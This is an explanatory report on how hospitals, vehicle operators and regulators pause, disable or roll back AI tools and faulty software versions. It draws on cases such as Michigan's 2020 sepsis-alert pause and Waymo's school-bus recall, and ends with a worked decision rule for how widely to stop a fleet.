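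Decision support that runs in the background is harder to stop for one patient. A hospital may automatically send every head CT to a bleed detector before anyone has asked the patient. Hiding the result is enough if the patient only objects to AI influencing the diagnosis. If the patient objects to software analysing the scan, the refusal has to be in a field of the record that each tool checks before it runs, because a free-text note won't stop the tool. With only a note, the hospital would have the same problem Anthropic had when it couldn't separate its users by nationality, except that the hospital shouldn't fall back on withdrawing the tool from every other patient.

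Even a working opt-out can't remove all the effects of AI on a patient's care. If the detector moves other patients' scans with suspected bleeds up the reading list, the patient who opted out may wait longer for a radiologist.

Patients may generally decline a test or treatment, even a beneficial one, which is a reason to honour a refusal of an AI tool too. However, a hospital could argue that background software is part of its equipment, like the alarm on a heart monitor, and that switching it off for one person creates a gap that staff might overlook. That argument is strongest for a safety check that nobody can easily replace, and weak for a note-writing tool, where a refusal only adds a few minutes of typing. If a hospital can't exclude a patient from a tool, it should at least tell them before treatment, while they may still be able to go elsewhere.

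## Stopping a clinical AI across a hospital or health system

A doctor can dismiss an alert for one patient, but stopping a tool for every patient requires someone with access to the systems that run it, such as an analyst in the hospital's IT department or an engineer at the vendor.

### Where the switch sits

A sepsis model needs data from the health record, a computer to run on and a screen to show the result. A hospital can stop the model at several points, and different people usually control them.

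| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings in the health record | The hospital's record analysts | Hides alerts or scores from some or all staff | The model may keep feeding scores to other software |
| The link that carries data to the tool | The hospital's interface team | Cuts off new data | Old scores may stay on screen, and other tools may lose the same data |
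| The vendor's server | The vendor | Ends the calculation for one customer or for all | The hospital has to ask, and wait |
| The device or workstation | Clinical engineers or bedside staff | Stops one machine | Identical machines keep running |

Stopping a tool by cutting its data link can be risky. Some models treat a missing laboratory value as normal, so a patient whose results no longer arrive may get a reassuringly low score. The hospital should find out what each tool displays without data before it relies on this method.

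A hospital's power over the vendor's server depends mostly on the contract. The law firm Baker Donelson's overview, *AI Governance in Health Care*, advises hospitals to secure the ability to pause or roll back a tool. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US healthcare organisations, suggests that contracts require vendors to report incidents within 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity. A hospital also needs its own switch, because a model that scores patients every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient in 24 hours.

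### Hiding alerts, running silently and disabling

Hiding the alerts is the quickest way to relieve overloaded staff. The score can stay in the chart, where doctors can look it up. This suits a model that interrupts too often but whose scores may still be right.

If a hospital doubts a model's scores, it can run the model silently, so that the model keeps calculating but only a technical team sees the output. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) recommends silent running before a hospital introduces a model in a new setting. It is equally useful for a suspended model, because the team can compare the scores with what happened to the patients without alerts affecting the outcomes it measures. For example, researchers often identify sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt a doctor to place.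 But silent running protects patients only if the team also stops other software from using the scores.

Disabling a tool on one ward makes sense when the fault is specific to that setting. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic sepsis model at four US health systems, including Michigan. They think it probably detects infections patients already have on arrival better than those that begin in hospital. A hospital could keep the alerts in its emergency department and turn them off on inpatient wards. But patients and nurses move between wards, and a nurse who doesn't know the alerts are off may take the absence of one as a good sign.

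A fault in the model or its data calls for a stop everywhere. The 2026 results allow a rough estimate of how that would affect warnings at Michigan. Over 120 days, 1,345 of 32,642 hospital visits involved sepsis. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, the model would flag about seven patients a day who have or will develop sepsis, and about 44 who won't. Turning it off would remove both the correct and the false warnings. Staff would find many of the seven anyway, but perhaps later. When the model correctly flagged a patient at Michigan, it did so a median of about seven hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

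### The University of Michigan's pause in 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The model's score runs from 0 to 100, and the inpatient wards had set the alert threshold at 6. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, said in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported alerts rising to levels that "felt untenable".

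The committee made the decision. Singh also co-wrote the letter by Finlayson and colleagues, which attributes the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it now receives. COVID-19 also caused fevers, so fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis.

The letter calls the alerts spurious, but the later count at 24 hospitals, which Singh co-wrote, left open whether they were correct. The pause was defensible either way because, as Wong and colleagues pointed out in that 2021 study, hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could send nurses through a procedure that didn't fit a patient with COVID-19. Waiting would not have helped, since five weeks after the first cases the model's scores were high enough to trigger 1,504 alerts a day across the 24 hospitals, or 23% of patients.

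Michigan probably kept calculating sepsis scores after it turned off the alerts, because the 2021 study used scores up to 25 April. Nurses and doctors went on looking for sepsis without the alerts. Neither the letter nor the study describes a substitute screening procedure or reports how many cases staff caught late, so the two sources don't show whether the pause helped patients.

Michigan resumed using version 1 for alerts before it switched to version 2 in November 2024, even though the letter says that the committee decided to "decommission" the model.

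### Later tests of the sepsis model

The pandemic did not cause all of the model's problems. Michigan researchers tested version 1 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random scoring would get 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alerts for nearly one in five patients, most of whom did not have sepsis.

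The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that in a follow-up at the same university, version 1 did no better than chance when it had only the data from before a patient's first tests or treatment for sepsis. The model had used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who already suspected an infection.

Epic released version 2 in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can train on its own patients. In the 2026 test, version 2 had an area under the curve of 82% to 92% across the four health systems, compared with 65% to 84% for version 1. Version 2 also did better when Wong and colleagues looked only at scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis.

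Version 2 is much more accurate, but it still produces many false alerts. At the 60% threshold, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counted each prediction separately at another threshold and found about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital could still need to pause version 2 for the reason Michigan's nurses gave.

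Hospitals have also come to rely on such alerts. The 2026 researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but thought this wasn't feasible because the four health systems depended on the models for care.

### How well health systems can monitor and withdraw AI

Michigan had a committee that could act on the nurses' complaints. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, March 2026), a paper from Duke University's Duke-Margolis Institute, reported that no organisational practices for keeping patients safe around clinical AI had been widely adopted. Many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate the risks, and often no one is clearly accountable for an individual tool. The paper draws on an expert workshop and calls with health systems, which can't establish what share of hospitals have these problems.

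Incident reporting is a particular weakness. Patients and families often notice harm early, but most can't tell that an AI tool was involved in their care. Staff may not know either, and an ordinary incident form has no field for it. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its existing form. When a report is flagged, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team work with the tool's two designated owners, one clinical and one technical.

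Joyce and colleagues recommend that a hospital plan how to pause or disable a tool before using it, and prepare a substitute workflow. They also recommend a searchable inventory of all clinical AI tools that names the person accountable for each. Without such an inventory, a hospital may not know what it has to stop. According to Baker Donelson, staff use unapproved AI in 40% of hospitals.

Health systems do withdraw AI tools. *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI guide meant to direct patients to the right type of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it sent them to urgent or emergency care when another type of care would have suited them better. FMOL Health in Louisiana ended its contract for a billing tool before the tool went live. Both decisions were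 good, but few people depended on either product, so they are weak evidence that a hospital could stop a heavily used sepsis model overnight.

### Guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, so its advice influences them even when it is voluntary. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance asks hospitals to monitor AI tools according to risk, report errors to leadership and vendors, and share safety events confidentially with an independent body. It contains no explicit step for switching a tool off, so a hospital could follow all of it and still not know who can disable a tool with a dangerous fault.

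The Coalition for Health AI (2026) released more detailed playbooks on 27 May, covering eight areas that include lifecycle management and third-party vendors. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, has slides on the playbooks that show the lifecycle ending with an audit of whether to keep, refine or retire a tool. Such an audit is useful for a tool that is slowly getting worse, but it isn't an emergency procedure.

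The playbooks also informed the Joint Commission's new voluntary certification, according to the Coalition for Health AI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). The certification covers how an organisation governs AI, not individual products, so it doesn't show that a particular tool has a working off switch.

### A planned shutdown from detection to restart

The Health Sector Coordinating Council gives the most practical instructions for a shutdown, including containment, recovery and the return to normal operation. The hypothetical case below applies them to a sepsis model at a health system with 400 inpatients.

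At 2 a.m. on Monday, a routine update to the health record system changes the code for a blood test. The model stops receiving the result, and its scores fall. Nobody complains, because staff notice extra alerts much more readily than missing ones. On Wednesday morning, a monitoring dashboard shows that the share of patients with alerts has dropped from 9% to 4%.

The council suspends a tool when the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it running. Here, a low score could falsely reassure a doctor, so at 10 a.m. the hospital hides both scores and alerts and leaves the model running silently. Before anyone changes the settings, the technical team saves the logs that investigators will need. It also notifies the vendor.

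**Notice to clinicians.** The notice says that sepsis scores have been unreliable since 2 a.m. on Monday, that the tool is now off in every ward, what staff should do instead and when they can expect an update. An email won't reach a nurse in the middle of a shift, so the nurse in charge of each ward repeats the notice at handover. The patient record shows "off" in place of the score, because staff could mistake a blank or a zero for low risk.

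Under the manual procedure, nurses screen each patient for signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast heart rate. Each patient gets three checks a day, one per shift, instead of 96 automatic scores. At five minutes per check, 400 patients take 100 hours of nursing time a day. If the hospital can't find those hours, it can limit the extra checks to patients at higher risk, such as those recovering from surgery.

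The review of affected patients has to cover the 56 hours since the update, when staff trusted the wrong scores. The team reruns the model with the missing results restored and lists the patients who should have triggered an alert. Doctors see those still in hospital the same day, unless they are already receiving treatment for sepsis. Other staff check the charts of patients who have gone home and call anyone who may be at risk. The hospital then works out whether it must notify regulators or patients.

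To restart the model, the team corrects the code and confirms that the model receives the right values, which may take only hours. Measuring its accuracy again takes longer. If the model catches 60% of cases, a sample of 100 cases gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. At Michigan's rate of 11 cases a day, a hospital would collect that sample in nine days, but a hospital with one case a day would need more than three months. After a simple coding fault, a hospital can reasonably restart the model once it has checked the inputs and rerun old cases, and then watch the results closely. The alerts can return on one ward first, and nurses should keep screening by hand until they see the alerts arriving.

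### Downtime drills

Hospitals already practise for downtime, when the whole health record is unavailable and staff work on paper. An AI shutdown is harder to notice because the rest of the record still works. A shutdown drill therefore has to test whether staff know the tool is off and whether they can manage without it.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends holding tabletop exercises with vendors, in which participants talk through an incident. These exercises can reveal that the only analyst with access to the alert settings doesn't work weekends, but not how long the alerts take to disappear from every screen.

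A hospital can practice stopping a clinical AI by hiding its alerts on one ward for a few hours while the model runs silently. A clinician outside the ward watches the scores and calls the nurses if a patient seems to be in danger, so the drill adds little risk. The hospital can measure the time from the stop order to the last alert, and ask the next shift whether anyone told them the alerts were off. It should hold some drills at night, when fewer people can change the settings.

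### AI agents in health records

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as reading a chart, drafting an order and messaging a patient. A hospital that requires an immediate off switch for agents has to specify more than it would for a sepsis score, because an agent may be halfway through a task when it is stopped.

Published guidance gives little detail on how such a switch should work. Joyce and colleagues mention risk thresholds at which an agent must hand over to a human, but don't explain the mechanism. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour. Its incident procedures cover suspending an AI system but include no step for unfinished tasks.

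A hospital can give each agent its own account in the health record. Disabling that account blocks any further changes by that agent, even if the vendor's server is still running. A shared account would make this much harder, since disabling it could also lock out staff or other software.

Blocking an agent's changes immediately can leave a patient's treatment incomplete. For example, an agent replacing one blood thinner with another might cancel the old drug just before the stop and never order the new one. The record system could prevent this by accepting either both changes or neither. For longer tasks, the agent should keep a list of completed and pending steps outside its own software, so that a nurse or pharmacist can finish the work after the agent has stopped. Messages already sent to patients need a separate check, because disabling the agent's account won't recall them.

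## Stopping one model version

When one hospital switches off a faulty tool, the same version may still be running in forty others, and a faulty robotaxi update may be in cars in several cities. A version stop shuts down every copy of the faulty version and leaves other versions running. The company has to know which version is faulty and where its copies are, and it needs other software for the affected systems to run.

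### What counts as a version

Any change to a model's weights, code, settings or supporting data can alter its behaviour and so makes a new version, even if the product's version number stays the same.

The record has to hold a model's release and its alert threshold separately to show which hospitals have to stop. For example, two hospitals might run the same release of a sepsis model, with one alerting at a score of 6 and the other at 8. If the scores are wrong, both hospitals have to stop, but if a threshold of 6 produces too many alerts, only the first does.

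A map update can matter as much as a software update. In May 2024 an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed for the resulting recall, lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a crash, including software that gave the pole a low damage score and a map with no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface. The recall defines the faulty product as software from before the 29 May release together with a map from before the 4 June update.

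Changes to prompts are easier to overlook. A tool that drafts visit notes with a language model sends the model a prompt, or written instruction, along with the transcript. If an analyst adds "keep it under 100 words" to the prompt, the tool may start leaving out drug allergies, even though its weights and code are unchanged. One way to catch such changes is to store a hash of the prompt, a short string calculated from the text that changes if even one character does.

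A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can replace it under the same name without the change appearing in the hospital's own records. Versions can also differ even when their weights are identical. According to Perez, Anthropic released one model under two names in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was Claude Mythos 5 with classifiers in front of it that diverted some requests to a weaker model. When Anthropic brought Fable back on 1 July after the government's order, it had added a classifier against a known way around the safeguards, so returning customers got a different version from the one they had lost. A hospital can ask in its contract for a fixed, dated version, but it can't keep that version running after the provider retires it.

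If every change of setting creates a new version, the number of versions grows quickly. Four software releases, three maps and two generations of sensors allow 24 combinations. A stop command should therefore be able to specify a single component, such as "any car with the map of 12 May", without listing every combination that contains it.

### Records of what runs where

Waymo can find its affected cars because it owns all of them and knows which software and map each one has. Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, recommend tracking versions so that an operator can check at any time what each vehicle is running. Tracking is harder for a manufacturer that sells its products, because it depends on customers' cars or hospitals' computers to report their versions.

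In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, cars have a software identification number called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the regulation the software must satisfy, such as 79 for steering, and an inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer has to change it only when an update needs a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same number can run different builds, so the number is useful for checking approvals but often too coarse to identify the version that has to be stopped.

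The unique device identifier used in medicine has two parts. The first identifies the manufacturer and model, and the second holds production details, which for standalone software include the version number. The identifier doesn't include a hospital's alert threshold or prompt. Software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device, such as some decision support software, doesn't need an identifier.

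A hospital needs its own inventory, with one line for each installation. A line might read "bleed detector 3.2, threshold 0.6, CT scanners 1 to 4, confirmed 6 a.m. today". The time matters because a workstation that received version 3.2 last month may since have gone back to 3.1. An inventory that only records installations would miss this, so the software should regularly report what is running.

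### Waymo's school-bus fault, step by step

In September 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the fault to an interaction between an existing feature and a software release dated 20 August. The feature kept cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and moved the car.

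A version stop for a fault like this has five steps.

1. **Identify the affected units.** Waymo counted 3,067 cars with software from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the release of 5 November.
2. **Block new installations.** New cars, and cars coming back from repair, must not receive the faulty version. Many systems also keep the previous version in a second storage area and return to it automatically if an update fails. After a version stop, the previous version is the faulty one, so the company has to block it there too.
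3. **Move running units to a safe state.** A car can't install a critical update while it is moving or carrying a passenger. The company can park the affected cars, restrict where or when they drive, or let them carry on until their next visit to a depot.
4. **Install another version.** Waymo's safety committee decided on 30 October to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November.
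5. **Confirm it.** Each car reports which version it is running, and the company checks that the behaviour has changed.

Waymo's filing mentions no restriction on the cars while they waited for the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that an NHTSA official asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had done so. That restriction would have been a sensible third step, because it would have suspended service for a few hours on school days and Waymo could have imposed it before anyone found the cause.

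The fifth step was the hardest. Austin counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo sent the district a letter on 5 November reassuring it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may still have been waiting for the fix, which reached the last car on 17 November, but that can't explain violations after that date. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Citations are an imperfect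 measure because they depend on a camera or a police officer catching the car.

Waymo could show that every car had the new software well before anyone could tell whether it made them stop for buses. Tandem had a similar problem when the first replacement for its phone app still drained some pumps' batteries.

### Recalls by software version

US recall filings describe faulty software by version, so they show how large version stops have been and how long they took.

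| Recall | Affected versions | Vehicles | Older version without the fault? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2023, misuse of Autosteer | All versions before the remedy | 2,031,220 | No | Update from 12 December 2023; 98.6% of cars done by mid-2025 |
| Waymo, June 2024, utility poles | Software before 29 May 2024, maps before 4 June | 672 | No | New software and map, 29 May to 6 June 2024 |
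| Waymo, May 2025, gates and chains | Software before 7 November 2024 | 1,212 | No | Update, 7 November to 26 December 2024 |
| Waymo, December 2025, school buses | 20 August 2025 release until that of 5 November | 3,067 | Yes | Update, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Waymo, May 2026, flooded roads | All versions in use | 3,791 | No | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April 2026 |

The legal recall can come long after the version stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had replaced the software in all its cars by 26 December 2024 but didn't file the recall until 12 May 2025. By then no car was running the old version, and the filing served to meet a reporting duty.

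Tesla's far larger recall involved Autosteer, which helps a driver steer but requires the driver to stay attentive. After a two-year investigation, NHTSA concluded that Autosteer's safeguards against misuse were too weak. Tesla disagreed but issued a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). An over-the-air update added more prominent warnings and extra checks, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. New cars got the corrected software from midday on 7 December, five days before the first cars already on the road received it.

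Tesla did not withdraw any of the two million cars from the road, and its filing contains no instruction to stop using Autosteer before the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that Tesla had updated 1,821,966 cars, or about 90%, by its report for the first quarter of 2024, and 2,002,587 by its report for the second quarter of 2025. After a year and a half, 28,633 cars still lacked the update, several times as many as Waymo's whole fleet. A company that owns its cars can bring all of them into a depot, whereas Tesla has to wait for some customers' cars to connect and install the update.

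### When rollback fails

Of the recalls in the table, only the one over school buses involved a fault that an older version didn't have. Rolling back to the software from before 20 August might have been quicker than writing a fix, since the older release had already been used on public roads. Waymo didn't mention a rollback in its filing. A fair reason to avoid one is that it would have removed every other improvement in the August release. Rolling back to a version older than the 7 November 2024 release would also have made the cars more likely to hit gates and chains again.

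UN Regulation No. 156 requires that a vehicle be able to return to its previous software version, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or is interrupted. The August release installed correctly, but vehicles running it drove past school buses, a problem that a rule about failed installations doesn't address.

Maps are another obstacle to rollback. Bhattacharjee and Shi warn that a planning program written for a new map format may behave unsafely with an old map. They recommend tying code, maps, calibrations and models to one release and installing them together, so that the parts always match. But rolling back the whole release also restores the old map, which would show the former layout of a junction that the city rebuilt last month. The company therefore also needs someone to keep producing current maps in the older format.

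A hardware change can rule out a rollback. Waymo runs its fifth- and sixth-generation systems side by side, and software that predates the sixth generation was not built for that generation's sensors. If a hospital has replaced its CT scanners, last year's bleed detector may never have been trained or tested on images from the new ones.

Stored data can make a rollback fail without any error message. Suppose version 1 of a risk model writes scores from 0 to 100 and version 2 writes probabilities from 0 to 1. After a rollback, the chart still holds version 2's values. A patient with a probability of 0.8 is in serious danger, but version 1 treats 0.8 as a score out of 100, which means almost no risk. The hospital has to convert or hide version 2's values before it turns version 1 back on.

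If every available version has the fault, the company must stop the whole fleet, unless the fault matters only in conditions it can avoid. In April 2026 an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo had no corrected software, so on the same day it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. The restriction reached the entire fleet within a day, while the school-bus fix took 12 days and the fix for gates and chains took seven weeks.

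Waymo did the same for freeways in May 2026 and again that November. It decided in June to issue a recall over construction zones and filed it on 2 July, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The November recall over closed lanes covers Waymo's entire self-driving fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and the interim remedy is to keep them off freeways. Waymo already had a corrected version for the other recall filed that day, over officers directing traffic by hand. It finished installing that version on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

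A fault in detecting pedestrians would have no such boundary, because pedestrians can be on nearly any street. The company would have to park every car unless it had kept an older version ready by updating its maps and regularly testing it on the current hardware. This upkeep is expensive for software that may never run again. For cars driven by one large model, Bhattacharjee and Shi suggest a cheaper fallback, a separate and more conservative driving program that takes over when something looks wrong.

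### Releasing a version in stages

A company can limit how many cars a future version stop affects by releasing each new version in stages. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe the usual sequence. The new software first runs in simulation, then in shadow mode, where it processes live data in a car without controlling the car. It then drives a small group of cars. If nothing looks wrong, the company expands the release to one city and then to several. Automatic monitors compare the updated cars with those still on the old version, and a significant difference can halt the release or trigger a rollback.

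How long the small group has to drive depends on how rare the fault is. If faults occur at random and at a constant rate, then:

chance of seeing at least one fault = 1 − e^(−miles driven ÷ average miles per fault)

For a 95% chance of at least one fault, the cars have to drive about three times the average distance between faults. With one fault per 100,000 miles, that is 300,000 miles. A hundred cars that each drive 200 miles a day cover 20,000 miles a day, so they need about 15 days.

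| | 100 cars | 3,800 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a day | 20,000 | 760,000 |
| Faults a day | 0.2 | 7.6 |
| Average wait for the first fault | 5 days | about 3 hours |
| Faults in 56 days | 11 | 426 |

The advantage of releasing a version to a small group of cars is almost entirely that fewer faults occur before anyone understands and fixes the problem. In the school-bus case, 56 days passed between the first known event, on 22 September, and the day the last car received the fix. At the rates in the table, a hundred cars would produce 11 faults in that time and the full fleet 426. A full release finds the fault much sooner, which would be a good argument for it if the company recognised the very first fault and stopped the version immediately.

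The 15-day figure also depends on the monitors recognising every fault. If they recognise only half, reaching the same confidence takes 30 days. The cars also have to drive when and where the fault can occur. A trial in July, or only at night, would probably have missed Waymo's faulty behaviour around school buses, however many miles the cars drove.

Staging does little to catch very rare faults. If a fault occurs once every ten million miles, a hundred cars would need 1,500 days, or more than four years, to drive that far, while 3,800 cars would need about 39 days. No company will wait four years, so companies end up testing for such faults on the whole fleet, and they need to be able to stop a version long after its release looks finished.

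Deciding how fast to release a new version is harder when it is a safety fix. Suppose a fleet has 7.6 faults a day and the company installs a fix evenly over 12 days. On average, half the cars still have the old software during that time, so about 46 more faults occur before the last car is updated. Sending the fix to every car on the first day would avoid most of these faults, but any mistake in the fix would then be in every car. The company doesn't have to choose between these risks if it can restrict the affected cars until they are updated.

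### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a cleared medical device normally has to submit it to the FDA again. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a plan for modifying AI software describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a bleed detector might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the retrained model only if it still finds at least 92% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. If the model finds only 90%, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the model.

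The rules are less clear once a version is in use. Guiding principles that the FDA published with its Canadian and British counterparts in October 2023 call for a way to detect and revert changes that don't meet their performance criteria, but leave the method to the manufacturer. The law also lets the FDA require a notification if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. Such a notification would help a hospital that can't measure the detector's accuracy itself.

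A manufacturer should treat a return to an earlier version as a planned change with its own tests. If version 2 of the bleed detector added support for a new scanner, a hospital that uses only that scanner can't return to version 1. The plan could identify such hospitals in advance and provide for switching the detector off at them.

These plans are also hard to combine with a hosted model from another company. A device maker can't promise to stay within tested limits if its provider can replace the model at any time. The device maker would need a provider that keeps one version unchanged and gives enough notice before retiring it.

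### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, with 109 recalls covering 935,063 units. Another 44 involved delayed or lost functions.

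Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Most AI devices (96.6%) had no recall in the year after clearance. The early recalls were concentrated in a few products, some of which were recalled several times.

The timing is a reason to watch a new device closely in its first year, and perhaps to install it at a few hospitals before the rest. Nearly all the devices reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, which doesn't require manufacturers to test a product on patients first. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. The study can't establish that the missing tests caused the recalls, and Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, which may omit tests that manufacturers carried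 out.

When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. An open recall may mean that hospitals are still using the faulty product, or only that the FDA hasn't closed the file. The published totals don't distinguish between these cases, whereas Tesla's quarterly reports give the number of cars still waiting for the update.

The study also leaves out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls. If a company noticed that version 3.1 of its detector was missing bleeds and sent every hospital version 3.2 as routine maintenance, that version stop would not be among the 182.

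## How wide a stop should be

After an incident, a company or regulator usually has to choose the scope of a stop before anyone knows the cause. A stop that is too narrow leaves other faulty systems running, while one that is too wide deprives people of a working service and may injure some of them.

### The argument for a wide stop

Copies of the same program tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, so a failure in one car is evidence about every other car running that program. This is much less true of people. If one taxi driver falls asleep at the wheel, the police have no reason to suspect that other taxi drivers are asleep too.

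Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. The first Waymo misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and the second Waymo made the same mistake. Neither car had a passenger, and nobody was injured.

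Some faults, such as a dirty sensor or a loose cable, affect only one car, and the first incident often doesn't reveal whether other cars share the fault. Even a fault in every car may cause incidents too rarely to justify a stop. Waymo's cars seldom meet a pickup towed at that angle. The company began sending out a fix nine days after the collisions, finished on 12 January and never interrupted its service. The recall covered 444 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024), and preventing another minor collision would not have justified parking them all for a month.

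### The argument for a narrow stop

Stopping can itself cause harm, as it did in Wuhan, but how much depends on the method. Stopping cars in the depot before the first ride of the morning leaves people without a taxi but does not expose anyone to traffic.

A stop can also replace a safer driver with a less safe one. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. In an earlier update, when the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash roughly every eight days.

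These are the company's own figures, but they come from crash reports that federal rules require and that anyone can check. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) is consistent with them. It compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage figures, but it can't show how often crashes happen. Insurance claims also support the figures and give a more direct comparison. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than people in the latest cars.

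The benefit of keeping the fleet running is probably still smaller than these percentages suggest. Waymo's comparison group includes drunk drivers, but a person who can't get a robotaxi may take a bus or a taxi with a sober professional driver. Waymo knows of no public data that would allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

### A decision rule

Whether a wide stop is worthwhile depends on five quantities. A unit is one car, or one patient whose care involves the tool. All harms and benefits are measured in the same terms, such as injuries.

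- p is the probability that the other units share the defect
- h is the extra harm per unit-hour if they do
- b is the benefit lost per unit-hour while a unit is stopped
- s is the one-time harm of stopping a unit
- T is the length of the stop in hours

Stopping one unit prevents an expected harm of p × h × T and costs s + b × T. The stop is worthwhile if the first amount is larger, which gives:

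stop all units if p > (s ÷ T + b) ÷ h

The harm a stop prevents and the losses it causes are both multiplied by the number of units, so that number cancels out. A company with 3,000 cars should therefore need no more evidence for a full stop than a company with 30, unless s rises with the number of cars stopped.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a shared defect would cause one extra injury per 10,000 car-hours (h = 0.0001), the cars normally prevent one injury per 100,000 car-hours (b = 0.00001), and the stop lasts 24 hours (T = 24).

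| Kind of stop | One-time harm per car (s) | Stop every car if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle, with cars parking after their trips | 0.0001 | 0.14 |
| Abrupt, with cars halting in the road | 0.001 | 0.52 |

After the first incident, the company's engineers might put p at 0.05, too low for either stop. Then a second car does the same thing. If a second incident that week had a 40% chance under a shared defect and only a 2% chance otherwise, it is 20 times likelier under a shared defect. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

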